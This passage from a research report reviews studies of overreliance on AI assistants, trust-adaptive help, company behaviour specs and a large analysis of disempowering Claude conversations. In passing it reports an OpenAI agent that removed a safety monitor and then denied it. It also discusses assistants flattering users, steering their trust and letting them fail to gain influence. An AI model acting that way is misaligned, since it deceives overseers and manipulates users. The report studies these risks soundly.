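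People who looked for assumptions overrelied significantly less than those who considered what might go wrong, but not significantly less than the control group. The prompts did not significantly change how demanding people found the work. Participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful, although people who used it overrelied more. Ghosh and colleagues cite similar results from 2021 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people disliked the features that most reduced overreliance.

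A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to show the opposite, with the assumptions prompt more than halving the odds of an accurate judgement compared with no prompt. But it also reverses the ranking of all four groups and reports higher accuracy on the tasks with errors, where the raw figures show lower accuracy. The simplest explanation is that the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If so, the assumptions prompt did better than the main comparison suggests, but the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

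Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six ways of slowing a chatbot down:

- The user must write a prompt of at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long as the prompt.
- The user must draft an answer before the chatbot replies.
- The user must hold down four keys at once to see the reply.
- The reply disappears after 15 seconds, and the user must reveal it again.
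- The chatbot writes one sentence at a time.
- The chatbot only asks questions.

All six made short writing tasks slower and more demanding for the 24 participants, but made them feel more strongly that the writing was their own. The effects on memory were less consistent. The extra effort was useful when it went into forming or interpreting an answer, but a nuisance when it went into meeting the interface's requirements. A feature that helped one person could hinder another who had a different goal or way of working.

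The largest recent test is *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026). In it, 297 people in the United States wrote two workplace briefs with an AI, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid work. For the first brief, about half had to fill in two panels before the AI wrote anything. The first panel had questions about the message, the reader, the desired outcome and the scope. The second offered ways to analyse the problem, structure the brief and check it. Everyone wrote the second brief with an ordinary chat window.

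| Measure | Used the panels for the first brief | Never used the panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Workload during the first brief (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Time on the second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Clarity and structure of prompts for the second brief (0–39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled the first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled the second topic three days later | 54% | 38% |

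The panels improved the first brief slightly. A language model that scored every brief from 1 to 4 put the difference at 0.09 points, and people who rated a sample put it at 0.44. The human raters saw the briefs' headings, which were more common in the group with panels, so presentation may explain some of the larger figure. A small advantage remained in the second brief, when participants no longer had the panels or the extra time that came with them. The results on what participants remembered are less certain because only about half of them answered those later questions.

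Participants who used the panels rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. Kewenig and colleagues expect people to decline such a feature if it is optional, because its benefits appear only after the work is done. For the second brief, 119 of the 297 participants copied much of the task's wording into their prompt to the AI, even though the best briefs could win a bonus.

The study is good evidence that prompts for reflection can improve AI-assisted work, but weaker evidence that they reduce overtrust. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's advice or measure whether people rejected bad suggestions. The briefs could have improved because participants gave the AI clearer instructions, even if they trusted it as much as before.

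### Showing people how much they have borrowed

A reflective writing interface gives people information about their reliance on AI as they write. Welzel and Vincent built one after a study in which 47 people completed two writing tasks about a short story, one of them with an AI's suggestion. People's writing was closer to the AI's text in vocabulary, structure and sentiment when they had seen that text. The effect was stronger in the task where the AI supplied a complete answer than in the one where it supplied an outline, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outline.

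In the interface, people paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars beside their draft show how similar the two are, updating as they write. The program doesn't stop them from copying. Four students tried it. One worked to make the bars go "down, down", and another saw from the bars that they could rely on the AI more.

This takes less time than a forced pause, but the bars measure resemblance rather than overreliance. A student can copy a correct sentence with good reason or reword a false one. Someone who tries to lower the bars may just get better at paraphrasing. The trial had four participants, so it shows little more than that the idea is usable.

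### Help that adapts to trust

People soon stop noticing a warning that appears every time, and those who already distrust an assistant don't need more reasons to doubt it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tested assistance that changes with the user's trust.

In their experiments, each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned who had been right and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When trust was below 5, the adaptive version added an explanation supporting its next answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong.

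One experiment used school science questions with two options each. The participants had university degrees and got 67% right on their own. Some had an assistant whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, and others had an overconfident one. The other experiment asked medical doctors to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms, with four options each. The doctors got 74% right alone, slightly more than the assistant's 71%. The assistants in both experiments were simulated, so the researchers could control their accuracy.

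Doctors' trust in the assistant strongly affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Adapting the help reduced both kinds of mistake in both experiments. The results below cover only the moments when trust was low or high and the person initially disagreed with the assistant, so the improvement over all 30 problems was smaller.

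| Adaptive help | Effect on the mistake it targeted | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in favour, when trust was low | Rejected correct advice 13–31% less | Improved by 10–19% |
| Reasons against, when trust was high | Accepted wrong advice 10–23% less | Improved by 8–20% |

The same explanations helped less when everyone saw them every time, and always showing reasons in favour made the doctors less accurate. In another test, on science questions, making people wait ten seconds when their trust was high also reduced overreliance. Showing a ten-second message that "the AI is thinking" when trust was low did not help, and the AI was doing no extra thinking during that time.

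The approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, on the science questions. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy was 67.8% with adaptive help and 58.4% without it. When trust was low, people rejected 44% of the model's correct answers with adaptive help, compared with 65% without it. When trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers with adaptive help, compared with 56% without it.

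These are some of the best results for any remedy, but they depend on information that assistants seldom have. Participants reported their trust after every problem and learned the right answer immediately. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of answers instead, the best method's estimates correlated at only 0.51 with what people reported, and no method detected low or high trust well. An assistant could ask for a rating each time, but few people would put up with that for long.

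The method also treats very high trust as a warning sign, whether or not the assistant deserves it. Joan rightly trusts her assistant's newspaper searches and distrusts its transcripts, but an assistant that responded only to her trust would argue against its good searches and in favour of its bad transcripts. Srinivasan and Thomason recognise this, and suggest that future versions compare a person's trust with the assistant's reliability.

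### When not to help

Too much advice can make people stop listening. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models an assistant that weighs the value of a tip now against the risk that the user will later ignore the assistant or switch it off. The paper's example is a car that gives a collision warning every time the driver parks in their own garage.

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of choices when some relevant information is hidden. At each step, the assistant observes whether the situation is familiar to the person and decides whether to give advice. It can't observe the person's engagement, θ, the probability that they will follow advice if they get it, so it estimates θ from whether their decisions turn out right. Its reward depends only on correct decisions, now and later, so it must plan for how its advice affects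 later engagement.

Engagement changes by a rate η. If the person would have been right without the advice, engagement falls:

θ_new = θ × (1 − η)

If the advice prevents a mistake, or the person makes one after ignoring advice or receiving none, engagement rises:

θ_new = θ + (1 − θ) × η

If the assistant stays silent and the person is right, nothing changes.

Suppose η is 0.3 and a driver starts with full engagement, so θ is 1. Five needless warnings in the garage reduce θ to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The driver then reaches an unfamiliar junction, where they would choose correctly 30% of the time on their own. Since they now follow advice only 17% of the time, a warning gives them a 42% chance of choosing correctly (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3), compared with 100% if they hadn't received the needless warnings.

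Steyvers and Mayer tested the model only in simulation. In an example with 100 decisions, the simulated person was right 91% of the time with an assistant that chose when to give advice, 85% with one that always gave it and 77% with one that never did. Across many runs with the same settings, choosing when to advise beat constant advice by only three percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the simulated people often made mistakes in familiar situations too, because constant advice was then the best policy.

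The model also assumes that the advice is always right, so a person who stops listening can only lose. With a real assistant, a drop in engagement might be a sensible response to bad advice, and a program that tried to restore it would then be encouraging overtrust. Researchers would need to test both the changes in engagement and the policy on people before anyone could rely on them.

### Does friction drive people to less careful tools?

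People who find an assistant annoying can use another one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 170 active users of AI chat services had used an average of 2.83 of them, and only 17.6% used just one. If a careful assistant takes ten extra minutes of their time, most of these people could switch to another service they have already used.

A remedy for overtrust can help everyone who keeps using it and still do harm overall if it drives enough people to a worse assistant. Suppose each person accepts 20 wrong answers a year from an ordinary assistant, 10 from one that makes them pause, and 30 from a competitor. If the ordinary assistant adds pauses and more than half its users leave for the competitor, its original users will together accept more wrong answers than before.

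One response is to use friction sparingly. Srinivasan and Thomason's adaptive help worked better than constant explanations, and part of the benefit of Kewenig and colleagues' panels remained in a task without them. An assistant might need to slow people down only while they learn what it can do, or only before they send an email they can't take back. People may also accept some effort if the work feels like their own, as it did with all six of Chen and Gero's designs.

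Designers could also let people choose the friction. *Reflective Computing* (2026) reviewed twelve AI systems and found that the ones that slow people down usually impose a pause rather than invite one. But Kewenig and colleagues warn that invitations are easy to decline. Joan might do better to set a rule in January, such as "make me listen to the tape before I paste in a transcript", than to decide again each evening when she is tired. In the puzzle experiment in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, people liked automatic help whose timing they had set beforehand, even though each move it made cost them five cents. That is encouraging, but nobody in these studies could switch to a rival tool, so they don't show how many people friction would drive away.

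### Is managing trust a form of steering?

An assistant that estimates how much Joan trusts it and picks its arguments accordingly is trying to change her mind. When she has doubts, it gives reasons in favour, as a good salesman would. A company could use the same estimate to find when she is most likely to accept a paid recommendation. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, silence never lowers engagement and an unaided mistake raises it, so an assistant could sometimes gain influence by letting a person fail. The simulated assistant did give advice in unfamiliar situations, because mistakes also reduced its reward, but an assistant rewarded for continued use might not.

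Srinivasan and Thomason reply that their method is meant to help people notice when trust is getting in the way of their reasoning, not to make them behave in a certain way. They oppose using it to misrepresent what the AI believes, and recommend telling people that the assistant is modelling their trust. *Reflective Computing* similarly proposes that AI shouldn't use people's hesitations to steer their opinions.

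A further reply is that an assistant can't avoid affecting trust. A confident tone raises it and a list of caveats lowers it, whether or not anyone planned the effect. Designers can only choose the kind of influence, and Colburn's test for covert influence helps to distinguish the kinds. If Joan learned that her assistant gives counterarguments when she has been accepting everything, she could still find them worth reading. If she learned that the "thinking" message was only a delay, it would lose any effect it had on her. That message appeared in the same study that includes a warning against misleading people, which shows how easily a well-meaning designer can mislead them.

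Disclosure doesn't answer the whole objection, because an assistant that says only true things still selects which ones Joan sees and when. She would be safer if the reasons on both sides were always one click away, so that the assistant chose only what to put first. It would also help if the developer judged the system by whether people made better decisions, since judging it by how often they accept its advice rewards it for gaining more trust than it deserves.

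### Effects on people's aims

None of these experiments tested whether a remedy changes what people set out to do. Most assigned the task, then counted right answers or scored the writing. Kewenig and colleagues came closest because their panels asked people to state their goals, but the study measured how clearly people did so for an assigned brief. The four students who tried the reflective interface chose their own topics, but the researchers studied how they used the AI's text. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested such remedies within single sessions, which are too short to show a drift like Joan's.

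A well-targeted remedy, such as accurate warnings about the transcripts, could even make that drift worse. Suppose Joan's assistant asks her to check every doubtful passage, and each check takes two minutes. A chapter based on newspapers might have five such passages, which would take ten minutes to check, while one based on interviews might have 60, which would take two hours. In a trial that counted only errors, the checks would look like a success even if they led her to drop the interviews.

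## What do AI companies ask of their assistants, and how is it tested?

The largest AI companies publish documents describing how they want their assistants to behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft published its own rules in September 2026, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Developers can use these documents to produce training examples, so a sentence about what users "really" want may eventually affect what Joan's assistant does when she asks for newspaper reports.

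OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five core values on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats faithfulness to intent as the foundation and describes it as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

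Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts it with OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI mostly sets out principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more weight on the character it wants Claude to have. On the questions in this report, though, the two companies give fairly similar advice.

### When a request and a goal conflict

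OpenAI wants its models to infer people's goals. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they must understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

A model that does this could easily become paternalistic. OpenAI tries to prevent that in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. It warns against following instructions only literally or aiming for immediate approval, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a person might respond to relevant information, an overlooked consequence or a chance to think. It can then raise the point, but it must not treat its prediction of what the person would decide as the person's actual decision.

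OpenAI gives the examples that a user might regret sending an angry email, or might recognise on reflection that a choice that seems harder now "better serves their deeper commitments". The second example fits Joan well, since the interviews are harder but she cared about them more. If she asked for an outline based on newspapers, an assistant following this guidance could mention the interviews, and would then write the outline if she still wanted it.

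Anthropic reaches much the same position by distinguishing a person's immediate desires from their final goals. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what people "really" want, and tells it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Claude can voice concerns about a decision that is the user's to make, but should respect the decision. Anthropic wants Claude to take people's projects seriously, however mundane or idiosyncratic.

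Both companies leave the hardest part, deciding when to bring up an earlier goal, to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems to be one of the obvious examples, because most people know they might regret sending it, and they lose little by waiting an hour. It is much less clear whether an assistant should question an outline that someone cheerfully asks for after three months of work in the archive.

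Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes text that companies could add to these documents. It describes the assistant as a thoughtful and caring adviser, not a decision-maker, and recommends that it often ask clarifying questions before advising. It also acknowledges that the assistant must weigh this against the risk of being annoying or pushing an agenda.

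### Overtrust and changed aims in the rules

OpenAI deals with overtrust mainly by asking its model to be honest. According to Newsroom America, the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. It should also approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a particular perspective, and it shouldn't adopt one because it guesses they would like to hear it. These rules should remove some causes of overtrust, such as flattery and false confidence, but they can't ensure that users take honest warnings seriously.

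Anthropic accepts that people will rely on AI for things they can't check themselves, as they rely on an encyclopedia or a doctor, but it wants their trust to depend on how reliable the AI is. In a 2024 report on the ethics of advanced assistants, Google DeepMind researchers distinguished trust in an assistant's competence from trust that its aims fit the user's.

Anthropic considers it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case relying on Claude is fine. It is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

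These rules cover part of what happened to Joan. It's fair to say that she relied on her assistant that spring in a way she wouldn't endorse, but the assistant would have had trouble recognising this because she would have endorsed each search. OpenAI's guidance on reflection has the same limitation, since it helps only if the assistant notices a choice. Anthropic has another test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, that is a sign that something has gone wrong. This resembles Colburn's idea of covert influence and should catch an assistant that talks users out of trips it can't book. Joan's assistant would pass, because it could tell her openly that it is good with newspapers.

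OpenAI's new guidance on context may help more. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should use a person's history to adjust its help, but should not overgeneralise from that history or let it override the details of a request. An assistant that followed this would be slower to conclude from a month of searches that Joan was writing a newspaper history, and less likely to hold her to January's plan after she had dropped it.

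All of this describes what the companies want, and whether models follow the rules needs separate evidence. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin points out that a week before the update, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic. The study defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

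Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressing them to put economic needs above the environment when that isn't what they care about. Or it might distort their action if they know the facts and care about the forest but are short of time, and have the assistant write a public comment that fails to express their view.

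The researchers could seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly rated the potential for distortion. They first used a small model to filter out conversations where distortion was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion. The table combines the study's descriptions with the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary.

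| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

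The severe rates are low, but the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%).

In many of the worrying conversations, people asked for the answers they got, such as whether a partner was "toxic" or what to write to someone they were dating. Some kept coming back for the next message over 50 or 100 exchanges. Anthropic concludes that people mostly gave up control voluntarily and that Claude obliged them. Reducing flattery would therefore help, but it would not be enough.

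### Why potential is not harm

A high rating means that a conversation could easily go wrong, not that it did. The researchers compare such a conversation to a visit to the doctor. Doctors control prescriptions and know far more than their patients, so even a good doctor, who doesn't disempower patients, has a great deal of potential to do so.

The researchers also looked for signs, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", that people had actually acted against their values or on false beliefs. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of distorted value judgements. Combined with the rates in the table, these figures imply that about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs showed signs of distorted beliefs, and about one in fifty with the same potential to distort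 actions showed signs of distorted actions. The true shares are probably higher, because people who regret sending a message have little reason to go back and tell Claude.

The ratings are less certain than they appear from the figures. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is an easy standard on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. Even a low error rate can also greatly distort the count in a rare category. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the conversations it rated severe. Other cases may have gone uncounted, because the first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the full rating.

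In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down and sent to Anthropic, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't their own. It stayed high when users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

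A developer that rewarded responses in training for getting a thumbs up would reward some of the conversations it ought to worry about, and people who later regretted those conversations would help correct this only if they came back to say so. Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't explain the rise, which could reflect changes in who sends feedback as easily as changes in Claude or in how people use it.

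In this study, each of Joan's conversations would probably rate "none", because Claude gave her accurate reports of a fire, made no moral judgements for her and sent no messages in her name. Her actions did drift away from her values, which the study's definition covers, but this happened between conversations, and the researchers could look at only one transcript at a time. The study is therefore very weak evidence about the gradual adaptation of aims, though it is strong evidence about a kind of dependence that shows up within a conversation, at least for the models people used in 2025.

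### Testing single replies

A benchmark of support for human agency scores a model's replies to a set of invented user messages. It might check whether the model asks a question when a request is unclear, or tries to change the user's values. Such tests are easy to repeat for each new model and can show that support for agency isn't a single skill. In results from 2025, models gave low to moderate support overall. Claude models tended to score highest, but did worst at leaving users' values alone.

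The harder case is a passing wish that conflicts with a stated goal. Suppose a student tells her assistant on Monday that she wants to learn to write essays, then asks it on Thursday to write one for her. Writing the essay without comment would ignore her goal, but refusing would take the decision away from her. Under the companies' rules, a good reply would mention the goal, perhaps offer an outline instead, and respect her choice.

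A fair test needs a second version of the story, in which the student says on Thursday that she has dropped the course and just needs something to hand in for her records. Her goal has changed, so bringing up Monday's would be tiresome. A benchmark with only the first version would reward assistants for sticking to outdated goals, the kind of behavior that *When History Overrides Intent* found in language models.

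The scores also depend on what the test's author considers a good reply. In the Forethought proposal, leading models answered questions about important decisions, but they raised the considerations its author cared about less often than the author wanted. A reader who worries more about nagging might have preferred the models' answers. Even a benchmark that everyone agreed on would measure only how a model replies to one message, while Joan's drift involved hundreds of reasonable replies.

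### Following the same people for longer

Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, came closer to studying drift by looking at the same people over time. They were interested in people who treat language models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship. They built a tool that lets people donate their chat histories while protecting their privacy, and analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 participants and 68,000 from public collections.

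In both datasets, people used models this way more often over time. The public data, which covered 2023 to 2026, also showed more of this use among younger users. The participants who donated their histories often hadn't realised they used models this way, and they expressed dissatisfaction once they saw the tool's analysis.

If people don't notice how they rely on an assistant, as that last finding suggests, a survey that asks them about it will miss some of the reliance. And if they dislike the reliance once they see it, they don't endorse it on reflection, which counts for more than a researcher's opinion of their habits. But people who have just learned that they consult a chatbot as an "oracle" may feel they are supposed to be dissatisfied, so it would be better to show them the plain record and let them describe it before giving them any such label.

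Even a complete chat history leaves out most of the information needed to study a person's aims. Joan's chat history would not show the interviews she put off or any she held away from her computer.

Companies are well placed to study how people use assistants over months, but they have reasons not to keep conversations that long. Anthropic retains Claude conversations for a limited period, so it had to use the feedback set to look at trends. Its safeguards also work mostly on individual exchanges and can miss patterns that develop over time. The company suggests user interviews, analysis of multiple sessions and randomised controlled trials. People who agree to take part in a six-month study could provide the missing long-term data without companies having to store everyone else's conversations.

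### A trial that could detect changed aims

In a trial with people planning local histories, researchers would need to record the participants' aims first, randomly assign them assistants with different strengths, and compare the projects months later.

Each participant would first describe their project in their own words. They would then divide 100 points among its parts, according to how sorry they would be to lose each one, and say what kind of discovery might change their mind. The researchers would withhold these answers from both the participant and the assistant until the end.

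The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of four assistants. One would be good with newspapers and poor with speech, one the reverse, one good at both and one poor at both. All four would look the same and have no memory of earlier sessions, so that differences between the groups came from the assistants' abilities rather than from the assistants' guesses about the user. The researchers wouldn't hide the assistants' strengths, because the trial studies people who learn what their assistant does well.

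After six months, everyone would divide the 100 points again. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Assistant | Points for newspapers at the start | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good with newspapers only | 40 | 58 | +18 |
| Good with speech only | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Good at both | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Poor at both | 40 | 49 | +9 |

People in every group moved towards newspapers, perhaps because arranging interviews is hard work whatever software one has. From the first group alone, researchers would wrongly attribute all 18 points to the assistant. The 12-point difference between the newspaper assistant and the speech assistant is the effect of what they were good at. Comparing the newspaper assistant with the one that was good at both also tests a remedy. Here, making the newspaper assistant good with speech as well would have prevented 8 of the 18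 points of drift.

The trial would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × (σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the changes, a measure of how much they vary from person to person, and d is the difference to detect. If σ is 25 points, detecting a 12-point difference takes about 70 people per group, but detecting a 5-point difference takes 400. If a quarter of the participants drop out, the researchers would need to recruit about 370 people for the larger effect and over 2,100 for the smaller one. They should also report who dropped out of which group, since giving up the book altogether is a change of aims too.

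Points alone could miss some of the drift. Joan might go on giving 60 points to the interviews while spending all her time on newspapers, so people who don't know which assistant each participant had should also judge the outlines and drafts. To check whether recording their aims makes people stick to them, the researchers could have half of each group write only a short description of their project at the start, then compare the two halves' drafts.

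To separate a loss from a change for the better, the researchers could ask participants to reread their first answers and explain what had changed. They could also use Elster's test of whether a change reverses, by spending the last two months of the trial with everyone using the assistant that is good at both. If people who had moved to newspapers didn't become interested in the interviews again, they might have learned something or become used to the new aim, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the trial.

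This design raises an ethical problem because it could cause the loss it is meant to detect. A participant whose assistant is poor with speech might put off an interview with a neighbour who then dies. The researchers could give everyone a recorder and help arranging interviews in the first month, though this would probably reduce the drift they want to measure. Or they could choose projects in which nothing is lost by waiting, such as learning one of two musical styles, and accept that the results may apply less well to books like Joan's.

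A company could run a cheaper version of this test whenever it improves one skill. Before releasing much better transcription of dialect, for example, it could invite users with long projects to describe their aims, give a random half of them the new skill three months before the others, and compare what both halves were working on at the end. Nobody would get a worse assistant than they already had, and the delay would be no longer than in many product releases. The company would have to keep the descriptions away from its advertising and training teams, because a record of what people most want to do and how easily they were drawn away from it would help anyone who wanted to steer them.
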